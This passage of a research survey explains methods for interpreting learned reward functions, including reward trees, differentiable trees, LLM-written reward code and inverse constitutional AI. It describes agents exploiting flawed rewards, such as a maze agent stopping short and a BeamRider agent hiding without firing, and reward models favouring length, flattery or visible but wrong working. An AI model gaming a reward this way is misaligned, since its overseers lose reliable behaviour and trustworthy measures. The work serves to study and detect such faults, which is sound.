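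Looking at single cases still reveals faults in current systems. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) examines a reward model that estimates a robot's progress on a task from video, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one cup-stacking episode, the estimate was about 0.5 before any cup had moved, which the paper attributes to some cups that were already stacked at the start. Training on this reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. In a failed pouring attempt that a person had scored at 0.4, the estimate rose to 0.77, apparently just because the cup was moving.

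These explanations are plausible, and a video of the same table with the cups apart would test the first one. The pouring episode also shows that a single case can reveal little about behaviour. After further training on simulated failures, the model made nearly the same mistake on that episode, but a robot trained with it poured successfully in 60% of trials, up from 35% with the original model.

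### From pairs of trajectories to a feature model

So far, people have had to read the examples and think of the features. Wehner and colleagues automated more of the route. In their burning-building experiment, described earlier, a network learned from pairs of trajectories, each made up of something the agent did and an alternative to it. A search looks for alternatives that do well on six criteria:

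| Criterion | What the search favors |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward between the two trajectories |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier pairs |
| State importance | A start at a moment when the choice of action matters |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward, since a trained agent would be likely to choose it |
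| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The last step of the route requires a property to change by itself, and these criteria conflict there. Proximity keeps the two trajectories similar, but validity favors a big difference, which often takes several changes. Even one different step in a trajectory can change the agent's position and its distances from the nearest person and the fire extinguisher.

Wehner and colleagues want pairs to start where the agent strongly prefers some actions, but their printed formula for state importance is largest where the agent is undecided. With two actions, it gives 0.69 for an even choice and 0.06 for a 99% preference. Either the formula's sign or the description must be wrong.

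The search builds an alternative one action at a time. Before each action, it tries ten random continuations, scores the resulting pairs by a weighted sum of the criteria, and takes the action with the best results. It repeats this from every state in the recorded trajectory and keeps the best pair. The search takes about 15 seconds. A simpler method, which takes about five seconds, departs from the recording for three actions and then follows the agent's usual policy.

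Networks trained on pairs from the full search predicted unseen rewards best, followed by those trained on pairs from the simpler method. Networks trained on random pairs did much worse. Among the criteria, giving more weight to validity improved the predictions most. The networks stood in for human readers, but they can compare dozens of features at once and a person can't, so people might benefit more from short, simple pairs than the networks did.

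Wehner and colleagues gave the stand-in network 46 numbers describing each trajectory instead of the raw trajectory. These included how many people the agent rescued, how many steps it spent at the fire extinguisher, how far it was from the nearest person and how long it stayed in each quarter of the building. This turned the examples into a feature model, but not quite a feature-based explanation. A four-layer network combines the named inputs, so there is no list of how much each one adds to the reward. A linear model of the same 46 numbers would provide such a list, perhaps with less fidelity.

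The network's correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned rewards is low for a task whose true reward is so simple. The true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step at the extinguisher, so three of the 46 features (the number of people rescued, the number of steps at the extinguisher, and the trajectory's length) determine its average exactly. The features would therefore have been enough if the learned function had matched the true one. Wehner and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few pairs, or that the features may have lost information. They also found that the learned function often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike.

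*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. Wehner and colleagues' burning building is also a gridworld, small enough for a person to list most of what could matter. Even so, none of their 46 features measures the agent's distance from obstacles. If the learned function had rewarded standing next to an obstacle, extra pairs could not have revealed this in the explanation until someone thought to add such a feature.

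## Can selected states be turned into rules?

To write a rule from high-weight states, a person looks for a feature those states share and makes it the rule's condition. But states that weren't selected may have that feature too.

Suppose a recording of a shooting game has 1,000 screens, 60 of them with high weights:

| | High weight | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy present | 40 | 600 | 640 |
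| No enemy | 20 | 340 | 360 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The 60 high-weight screens alone can't show whether a rule separates them from the other screens. Forty of them (67%) contain an enemy, so the rule "if an enemy is present, the weight is high" covers most of them. But the rule picks out 640 screens in all, and only those 40 (6.25%) have high weights, barely more than the 6% expected from picking screens at random.

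Bayes' rule shows what the list leaves out:

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{enemy}) = \frac{P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{high})\;P(\text{high})}{P(\text{enemy})} = \frac{0.667 \times 0.06}{0.64} = 0.0625$$

Inspecting the 60 screens is enough to calculate the 0.667, but calculating the 0.64 requires the whole recording. If only 10 of the other 940 screens contained an enemy, the same 60 screens would support a rule that was right 80% of the time. A reader with only the list could not distinguish these two cases.

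The list doesn't show where a condition stops, either. If every high-weight screen in the boat game has a crate one square away, "within one square" and "within four squares" fit equally well. Choosing between them requires screens with crates a little farther away, such as two or three squares. Even then, the rule would describe which screens have high weight, and further work would be needed to turn it into a rule about reward.

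A rule needs contrasting cases: states that meet its condition but get a different reward, and states that get the same reward without meeting it. Wehner and colleagues provided these contrasts one pair of trajectories at a time. Fitting a decision tree to every recorded step, including the unremarkable ones, provides many at once.

### How a reward tree learns its rules

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the reward trees that Bewley and Lecue introduced. Each branching point compares one named feature with a threshold, and each endpoint (leaf) holds a reward. The method builds the tree in four stages.

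The first stage estimates a return gᵢ for each trajectory i as a whole, without considering individual states. It chooses the estimates so that the Bradley-Terry formula fits the recorded preferences as well as possible, then rescales and shifts them so that all have the same sign. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so the sign is a deliberate choice. For a landing task, where an episode ends once the aircraft reaches the runway, Bewley and colleagues made all the rewards negative so that the agent would not gain by delaying the landing.

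The second stage turns returns into rewards for the leaves. Each step of a trajectory gets an equal share of the estimated return, and a leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall in it. If trajectory i has Tᵢ steps, of which nᵢₗ fall in leaf l, then:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\; g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Take three boat trips of ten screens each, with estimated returns of 12, 6 and 2. The shares are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 per screen. Suppose the tree asks whether a crate is within one square, and the answer is yes on four screens of the best trip, two of the middle one and none of the worst. The two leaves get these rewards:

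$$r_{\text{yes}} = \frac{4(1.2) + 2(0.6)}{6} = 1.0, \qquad r_{\text{no}} = \frac{6(1.2) + 8(0.6) + 10(0.2)}{24} \approx 0.58$$

The third stage, growth, selects the questions in the tree. It starts with a single leaf, tries every feature with every threshold that separates recorded values, and keeps the split that corrects the largest number of wrongly predicted preferences. In the boat example, a tree with no splits gives every screen 0.67, so all three trips tie. Adding the crate question gives the trips predicted returns of 7.5, 6.7 and 5.8, which is the right order. Growth continues until no single split helps or the tree reaches a size limit.

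The last stage, pruning, removes splits one at a time and keeps the version with the best balance between accuracy and size. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), a later account of the same work, states how much accuracy an extra leaf must add. If error is measured as a share of comparisons, the leaf must correct at least five in every thousand.

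The equal shares are the method's weak point. The crate leaf has a high reward because preferred trips spent more time there, but that would also be true if people preferred calm water and crates happened to float in it. Bewley and colleagues kept the equal division, though crude, because it proved more robust than several cleverer ones.

### Flying by a reward tree

Bewley and colleagues tested the trees in a simple flight simulator with three tasks: joining another aircraft in formation (Follow), pursuing one that turns erratically (Chase), and approaching a runway (Land). Each tree could choose from 30 features, such as altitude, roll and distance to the other aircraft. A program with a hand-written reward function supplied 1,000 preferences among 200 flights that the agent produced as it learned.

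They measured regret, which is how much worse an agent does with a learned reward than with the true one, as a fraction of how much worse a random agent does. Zero is as good as having the true reward, and 1 is as bad as flying at random. These are the medians over ten repeats:

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Tree with the older splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
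| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

(The older method, from Bewley and Lecue, split leaves to make the return estimates inside them more alike. A negative figure means that the agent did better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned version was easier to learn from.)

Agents trained on readable rules therefore perform somewhat worse, but on two of the three tasks the gap is small. It is widest on Follow, whose true reward is a weighted sum of three features. A tree can only approximate such a smoothly changing reward with constant steps, and within each step the agent gets no signal about which way to go. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the gap shrinks as the true reward gets more complicated, though three tasks are too few to tell. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted more of the preferences correctly than the networks did,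 but the agents trained on them still flew worse, so getting the direction of every preference right evidently doesn't guarantee a reward that is good to train on.

When the labelling program made mistakes, both kinds of reward function held up until about 20% of its answers were wrong.

### What the Chase tree got right and wrong

Because the true reward was known, Bewley and colleagues could check a tree's rules against it. They chose the best of the ten Chase trees, which has 17 leaves. The true reward for Chase is:

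$$R = -\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times \text{roll} + 100 \text{ if altitude} < 50\big)$$

Sight error is the angle between the direction the aircraft is pointing and the direction of its target. The tree uses all four features, broadly in the right way. It also learned the altitude limit of 50 and gives a low reward to anything below it. Agents trained with the tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights.

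The tree's rules do not include the ideal distance of 20. Their lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so no distance rule separates an aircraft at 20 from one at 5 or 40, although the true function deducts 15 points at 5 and 20 points at 40. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the data held too few comparisons to reveal the difference. The tree also uses features that are not part of the true reward, such as closing speed. This may have been harmless or even useful, since an agent closing in on its target will soon be nearer to it.

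One leaf of the tree is based on a single time step from flight 77, the eighth best of the 200, when the target was more than 73 units away. Every step of a good flight gets an equal share of the flight's return, so this bad position got a good reward. The tree shows this error on one line, next to a step count of one, whereas in a neural network it would be spread over thousands of parameters.

### Tracing a rule back to its examples

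A leaf's reward is an average over known time steps, and the return estimates used to compute it come from known comparisons, so a person can trace any rule back to its evidence. Bewley and colleagues did this for the altitude limit. The leaf for flying below 50 contains 30 of about 4,000 time steps, and these come from four flights. Forty-nine comparisons paired one of these flights with a flight that had visited the neighbouring leaf for higher altitudes, and the labelling program chose the second flight every time.

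The tree gives the condition and its threshold first, and the examples then show how well supported the condition is. All 49 comparisons agree, but only four flights went below the altitude limit. If all four had also been in steep dives, the comparisons could not have shown whether the altitude or the dive explained the preferences. The known formula settles the question in this experiment. With preferences from real pilots, which Bewley, Lawry and Richards left to future work, finding out would require a low, level flight.

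The tree can also explain a whole flight. Flight 191 passed through four leaves in its 20 steps. Its reward rose over the first 16 steps as the agent approached its target, then fell sharply when the aircraft dropped below 50. Bewley and colleagues knew of no method that could get such a compact explanation from a neural network.

### When the recordings lack the contrast

Fitting rules to all the data helps only if the data contain the contrasting cases. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, 62 people compared recordings of several simple tasks, including driving a car to a goal. The tree learned for the car task sensibly gives the highest reward for being very near the goal and a smaller one for being fairly near. But its other rules penalize being outside a narrow horizontal corridor and, inside the corridor, reward facing away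 from the goal.

The corridor arose because the car always started facing right. Goals on the right were therefore the easiest to reach, and most successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead. Staying in the corridor correlated with success but didn't cause it. Agents trained on this tree sometimes reached the goal and sometimes didn't try. In one late episode, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it and still earned one of the better scores.

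In another task, an agent had to cross a maze to reach food. The tree gave a large reward to the entire upper third of the maze, because nearly every recorded agent that got that far went on to eat. As a result, the agent trained on the tree learned to reach the upper third and stop there.

New recordings that the agent produces during training can supply what is missing. In a moon-landing game, one person compared flights as the agent learned. When the comparisons stopped after 100 episodes, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In a second run, the person spread the same number of comparisons over a longer period of training. By then some flights had come in fast and others slowly. The final tree penalized falling faster than 0.55 units per time step, and the agent landed softly. It would have been hard to derive a speed limit from the first run's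 high-weight states, because the function they came from didn't take speed near the ground into account.

### Trees that take pictures as input

These trees depend on named features, but an Atari reward function usually receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. People can't use a rule such as "if pixel 4,812 is brighter than 0.3".

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the thresholds with small learned functions. Each branching point, or node, looks at the whole input x and sends it left with some probability:

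$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here w and b are learned, and β controls how sharply the node splits. For Atari, each node also has a convolutional layer. Because the probabilities change smoothly, ordinary neural-network training can fit the whole tree to the preferences in a single stage.

The tree can then compute its reward in two ways. Suppose it has four leaves with rewards of 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and a screen reaches them with probabilities of 0.56, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.10. The soft reward averages all four leaf rewards, weighted by these probabilities, which gives about 0.65. The hard reward is the reward of the most likely leaf, 1.0. Only the hard reward comes from a single path of decisions that a person could follow.

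The nodes still have no names. To interpret one, Kalra and Brown sort states by how likely the node is to send them left, and they call the result a synthetic trace. This method returns to selected examples, but it improves on a list of high-weight states because the two ends of the trace show what falls on each side of a decision. The viewer only has to guess what distinguishes the two sides.

The traces worked well on a small test. An agent moved around a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the true reward was the digit's value. The top node of the tree mostly separated digits with a vertical stroke from rounder ones, and the two nodes below separated 1 from 2 and 0 from 3. Agents trained on the soft rewards earned 98% of the best possible return, compared with 99.5% for a neural network.

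With all ten digits, the tree needed a depth of four, with 15 nodes and 16 leaves. Agents trained with its rewards again did about as well as those trained with the network's, at 97% with soft rewards and 93% with hard ones. But at that depth the tree was hard to read, and Kalra and Brown could make out only some trends in how it sorted the digits.

### Good behaviour under a wrong reward

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole balanced on it. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Kalra and Brown trained reward functions on comparisons of random play, in which the pole nearly always fell long before the cart got near the edge. They then scored agents over 200 steps, first from the usual starting point and then from the edge of the track:

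| Start | Tree, soft reward | Tree, hard reward | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 191 | 200 | 156 | 200 |
| At the edge | 9 | 8 | 21 | 172 |

When the cart starts at the centre, agents trained on the tree behave well because keeping the pole upright happens to keep the cart on the track too. This correlation hides the problem, as with the car that brakes for a dashboard light. Kalra and Brown call this kind of hidden problem silent misalignment, by analogy with a software bug that produces no error message.

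Kalra and Brown could see the fault in the tree before any agent had trained on it. The tree has only two inputs, so they could draw each node's decision for every combination of pole angle and cart position. The decisions depended mostly on the angle, and none marked the ends of the track. A list of high-weight states would have been a poor way to discover this, since a picture of a tilting pole doesn't show that the function ignores the cart's position. But Kalra and Brown knew that the position should matter, and a missing rule is much harder to notice without knowing what to expect.

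For Atari, only the pictures at the two ends of each trace were available. In Breakout, where every brick the ball hits is worth points, the tree's top node separated screens with many missing bricks from screens with few. There was no sign that the tree detected the ball hitting a brick. An agent that maximizes missing bricks will look like a good player for most of the game. But a new wall replaces a cleared one, so the learned reward function would presumably give less reward just after the agent clears the wall than just before.

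In BeamRider, the tree's top node separated screens where the agent hits an enemy from screens where it misses. A second node assigned a reward of 1 to screens where a hit was about to happen and a reward of 0 to screens with the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy. Kalra and Brown then found that the screen also flashes yellow when the agent loses a life, and concluded that the tree had linked the flash with losing.

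This looks like the same flicker that appeared among Zhang and Kashima's 60 screens, although the reward function and training data are different. It makes their suspicion more plausible but does not confirm it, because the flash may affect their function's reward differently or not at all. Kalra and Brown's interpretation is also uncertain, because they inferred it from a few pictures and did not edit out the flash to see whether the reward changed.

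The agents' behaviour doesn't settle this question. Those trained on the BeamRider tree moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing, which fits a function that gives no reward for destroyed enemies. But a function that gives 1 when a hit is about to happen should encourage shooting, unless the flash loses more reward than the hit earns. Zero is the lowest reward this tree can give, so a flash can lose reward only if ordinary screens get more than zero. Agents trained on a standard neural network hid in the same way, but nobody had examined how that network scored the flash.

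The trees also performed worse on Atari. The best tree for each game scored 29 on Breakout and 95 on BeamRider, compared with 49 and 255 for the standard network (all scores are averages of the middle half of the results). Both trees used soft rewards, which mix all the leaves, and the hard rewards that a person could trace did worse.

### Fitting a tree to a finished reward function

Each of these trees is itself the reward function, so none of them explains a network that has already been trained. Another approach is to fit a tree to the trained network's outputs. Michaud and colleagues describe an early attempt by Russell and Santos (2019), who fitted decision trees to a given reward function. They ranked features by importance over all states and for individual states, and proposed trusting the features as an explanation if the two rankings agreed.

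Agreement between feature rankings is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because some rewards depend on features that matter only in rare states. In Chase, for example, the altitude limit affected fewer than 1% of the time steps. Altitude should rank high in those states and low elsewhere, but a test that requires the rankings to match would penalize the explanation for this difference.

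Michaud and colleagues object that a simplified model may miss the very faults that make a reward function dangerous. A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a network's rewards have a standard deviation of 20 and, separately, it wrongly deducts 10 points in 0.75% of states. That mistake adds this much to the variance:

$$10^2 \times 0.0075 \times 0.9925 \approx 0.74$$

The remaining variance is 400. A tree that reproduced everything except the mistake would account for 99.8% of the network's behaviour, and pruning would probably remove any rule that captured the mistake.

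Still, a finished network, unlike a fixed set of human judgements, can score any state. If the recordings contain no low and level flight, someone can simulate one and read off the reward. A tree fitted to these scores could have as many contrasting cases as its makers produce. Kalra and Brown suggested distilling existing reward networks, including those behind language models, into trees like theirs, but left it to future work.

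More recent distillation work has mostly focused on agents. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) turns a trained policy into a program in Prolog, a language of logical rules, and tests whether the program can play as well as the original network, which stays frozen. The same approach could in principle work for a reward function, and the test would be simpler, since the program would have to match a number for each state rather than play a whole game well.

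### Rewards written as programs

Language models can also produce rules, because they can write a reward function as code. *PROF* (2025) prompts a language model to write many candidate functions from a task description, then ranks them and improves the best. The model needs no examples to write the first candidates.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, start from examples instead, and their method shows what else examples need before they can become rules. The language model receives recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, and writes Python functions that should give the expert's states high rewards and the others low ones. A score measures how well each function separates the two. The model then gets the code of a promising function together with a sample of states that it handles badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version. After many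 rounds, an agent trains on the best function. Its recordings join the low-reward group, where they can expose loopholes, and the process repeats. (An agent that has become nearly as good as the expert will also add good behaviour to the wrong group.)

On four simulated robots, agents trained on reward functions coded by one of the two language models scored 83% to 98% as high as agents trained on the true reward. On three of the robots, they also beat two standard methods that learn neural-network rewards from 200 expert recordings, though only narrowly on two of the three. Finding each function took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

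These corrections use states that the current rule gets wrong, which is almost the opposite of how high-weight states are chosen. An expert's state with a low reward shows that a condition is too narrow, and a random agent's state with a high reward shows that one is too broad. Each state comes with the reward the rule gave it, so the error is easy to see.

Lopsided recordings are still a risk. If the expert always drove straight ahead, code that rewards driving straight ahead would separate the two groups well. Code can also be hard to read. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) criticizes Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes and revises reward programs, for producing rewards that lack interpretability. Still, a person can run a program on a test case or search it for a feature that shouldn't be there.

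### Rules first, examples second

All the methods that have produced working rules fit them to a broad set of states rather than starting from a shortlist of important ones. After fitting the rules, Bewley and colleagues used examples to see what a rule was based on, Kalra and Brown used them to work out what a node had learned, and Sapora and colleagues used them to find a rule's mistakes.

Zhang and Kashima's BeamRider function could be approached in the same order. Their segments contain 45,000 screens, and the function can supply a reward for each. The first step, and the hard one, would be to write a program that detects named properties on each screen, such as a flash, a destroyed ship or the distance to the nearest missile. The ten categories from the inspection would be a sensible place to start. A tree fitted to most of the 45,000 rewards could then predict the rewards of high-weight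 screens it had not seen. If its predictions were accurate except on screens with a flash in open space, the list of properties would be missing whatever the function responds to there.

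## Can preferred answers be turned into written principles?

For language reward models, each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one someone preferred. This gives a direct contrast, which a list of high-weight states lacks. A language model can read the pair and propose a rule in ordinary words, such as "choose the more polite answer". But two answers usually differ in many ways, so a single pair fits many rules.

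In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers for training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that starts from the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them.

### From comparisons to a constitution

The method has five steps:

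1. A language model sees one pair with the preferred answer marked and proposes several principles that could explain the choice. It repeats this for each pair.
2. A program converts the principles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each cluster, which removes most of the near-copies.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for the first answer or the second, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
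5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

The ranking depends on both coverage and accuracy. In AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons, the principle "choose the answer with a numbered list" applied to 12.2% of pairs and was right on 73.4% of those. "Choose the overly long answer" applied to 80.4% but was right on only 52.2%. Per 100 pairs, their net scores are:

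$$12.2 \times (0.734 - 0.266) \approx 5.7, \qquad 80.4 \times (0.522 - 0.478) \approx 3.5$$

The list principle therefore ranks higher, although it applies to only an eighth of the pairs. In Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots' answers, the length principle ranks higher, with a score of 13.8 compared with 11.2 for the list principle.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, agreement with the labels fell on every dataset they tried. As with reward trees, examples can suggest a rule, but choosing a good one requires using all the data.

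### How much the principles add

To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and counted how often the model chose the same answers as people. But language models often agree with people anyway, because their developers trained them on human preferences. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with every label flipped, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 27% of the flipped labels without a constitution and 66% with one. With about five times as many pairs, it matched 34% without and 61% with. The principles evidently carried information about the labels. However, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the flipped labels with the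 same constitutions. The effect of a principle therefore also depends on the model that applies it.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many of the proposed principles were too narrow. One was to select the answer that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The later steps can discard such a principle but not rewrite it, and the random choice in step 3 may keep it instead of a better one.

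Their first revision asks for more general principles and keeps the one closest to the centre of each cluster. The second also groups pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differ in similar ways, then shows the language model three pairs at a time. As a control, they used an unrelated constitution with principles such as preferring cats to dogs. The table shows how often a language model reproduced the labels on new pairs:

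| Type of pair | Original method | First revision | Second revision | Unrelated principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer rewritten to follow a known principle | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| Answers with clearly different ratings | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary pairs from a dataset on harmlessness | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The second revision helps when one answer is clearly better, but neither revision makes a difference on ordinary pairs. Even with the original principles, a model scores only about four points higher on those pairs than it does with principles about cats and dogs. Henneking and Beger note that the answers in this dataset differ so subtly that people also struggle to guess which one was preferred.

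### When two principles conflict

A constitution can contain the right principles and still not determine which answer to choose. Suppose it has two: choose the shorter answer, and choose the answer that explains its reasoning. In 40 of 100 pairs, both principles favor the same answer, and people chose it. In the other 60, the principles conflict, and two groups of people resolve the conflict in opposite ways:

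| Pairs with a conflict | First group chose | Second group chose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 factual questions | The shorter answer | The explained answer |
| 30 maths problems | The explained answer | The shorter answer |

Each principle is right on 70 of the 100 pairs for both groups, so the five-step method could produce the same list with the same scores for each group, even though the groups disagree about every conflict.

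A majority vote would tie on all 60 conflicts. Always putting one principle first would get 30 of them right. A language model might sensibly choose short answers to factual questions and explained answers to maths problems. Those choices would match the first group's preferences on all 100 pairs but the second group's on only 40. The constitution has no rule for when each principle applies, so the model's success with the first group would come partly from its own judgement.

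Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters. They distinguish three roles: a discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides how each principle votes on a pair, and an executor combines the votes into a choice. They tested three datasets with six sets of language models, selected up to 30 principles for each combination, and applied the same principles with different executors. These are the average accuracies on new pairs:

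| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote were less than four points apart in accuracy, but they chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two answers. If b is the share of pairs on which only the language model is right and c the share on which only the majority vote is right, then:

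$$b + c = 26.6, \qquad b - c = 64.5 - 60.7 = 3.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = 15.2,\; c = 11.4$$

Replacing one executor with the other therefore changes more than a quarter of the choices, but the gains and losses in accuracy mostly cancel out. Someone who saw only the principles and the accuracy would not notice that the choices had changed.

The single decision tree did worst, and the paper gives a mathematical reason. A tree needs at least 2¹⁵ (32,768) leaves to compute an exact majority of 31 principles, but only 63 to apply them in a fixed order of priority. A tree small enough to read therefore tends to rely on a few dominant principles, even if people's choices depend on many small considerations.

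Disagreement also arises before anyone combines the votes. When two different language models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair, they favored the same answer about 73% of the time (the paper reports both 72.2% and 73.0%). Some of the disagreement is noise, since a single model gave the same answer only 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task. The remaining gap suggests different models interpret the same words differently.

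The refined principles come from a procedure that tests each candidate on up to 100 comparisons and drops the clearly bad ones. The discoverer rewrites each mediocre principle using examples where it succeeds and where it fails. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, and majority voting became almost as accurate as the language model. Agreement between different annotators did not improve significantly. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution should be evaluated together with the models and the voting rule that apply it.

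### The labels and the reward model trained on them

Inverse Constitutional AI explains a set of labels. That explanation may not fully apply to a reward model trained on the labels, because the model may not have learned all the patterns in them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows the difference for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern if it predicts a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits the pattern out of some texts while preserving their meaning, and checks whether a trained classifier's output changes.

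One task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the tests on the data. In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no". The odds of the associated label were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, yet neither classifier relied on it. One classifier used all nine remaining patterns, and the second used only six.

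Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for patterns in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse answers for testing reward models. In its safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time. In the section on staying focused, most patterns concerned the length and formatting of the rejected answers. In the section on following precise instructions, they kept none of the 95 candidate patterns.

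Ravuru and Srivastava write that this recovers known biases of reward models. But they ran only the first half of the method, with no target model, so the results describe how the benchmark's preferred and rejected answers differ. Some of the patterns may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. To find out whether a particular reward model relies on the apology, someone would have to remove apologies from refusals and have the model score the refusals again.

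A reward model can also learn things from its data that no one would offer as a reason. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. For every pair, they compared the average probability that the models gave to the person's actual choice:

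$$\text{memorization} = \bar{P}(\text{pair in training data}) - \bar{P}(\text{pair held out})$$

If the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the memorization is 0.3. In a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of memorization was which model wrote each answer. The reward models had learned to favor the writing styles of popular models, and they memorized the cases where people chose differently.

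In a second dataset, the models did much worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. A principle such as "choose the clearer answer" could describe these people's choices well without revealing that the reward model treated them differently.

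The pairs the models memorized were also mostly ones where the person had strongly preferred one answer. An ideal reward model would instead learn a general rule for obvious cases and memorize the difficult ones.

These were small models, but strong reward models share at least their sensitivity to style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found that they favoured particular language models' styles and were affected by the order of answers. Known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence also persisted.

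Liu and colleagues traced the reward for bad clothing advice back to training comparisons. This method connects the data to the model, but the result is a set of examples. To test a written principle, someone has to change an answer and see what happens to the reward.

### Adding and removing a behaviour

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tested how 15 attributes chosen in advance, including broad ones such as clarity, affect a reward model's preferences. A language model rewrites the answers to change one attribute at a time, and the reward model compares them again. If the preference flips, that attribute could have decided the original comparison. If not, the rewrite is an example of a change that doesn't reverse the preference. The method can only identify attributes on the list.

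RewardExplainer, the system by He and colleagues described earlier, works without a preset list of behaviours. Its explainer, a small language model, first learns from GPT-4o's descriptions of other answer pairs and then proposes several behaviours for each new pair. A behaviour passes if adding it to the lower-scored answer raises the reward and removing it from the higher-scored one lowers it. The explainer then trains on comparisons between proposals that passed and ones that failed, which makes it more likely to propose behaviours that pass.

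In one example, the prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer worked through the steps, arrived at v = 24 and got a reward of 4.8. The other simply stated v = 4 and got 2.4. The explainer proposed "provides a step-by-step explanation". Adding steps to the short answer raised its reward by 1.3, and removing them from the long answer lowered its reward by 3.6, so the behaviour passed both tests. Since both answers were wrong, the reward function in this case rewarded visible working even when the working was bad.

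The table shows how many proposals passed both tests for three reward models. The RewardExplainer columns give the best result from three different explainers:

| Reward model | Preset attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before training on test results | RewardExplainer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.7% | 41.4% |
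| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 45.3% |

Training on the test results helps in every case, but more than half of the proposals still fail. The failed proposals would be hard to spot by reading them, because a proposed behaviour can be a real difference between two answers without affecting the reward.

If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, half of the proposals would pass each test and a quarter would pass both. The preset attributes passed each test less than 30% of the time, probably because the procedure discards a behaviour unless the higher-scored answer clearly shows more of it, and broad attributes often fail that check. Some of RewardExplainer's improvement may therefore come from describing the two answers more accurately rather than from predicting what changes the reward.

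### When an edit changes too much

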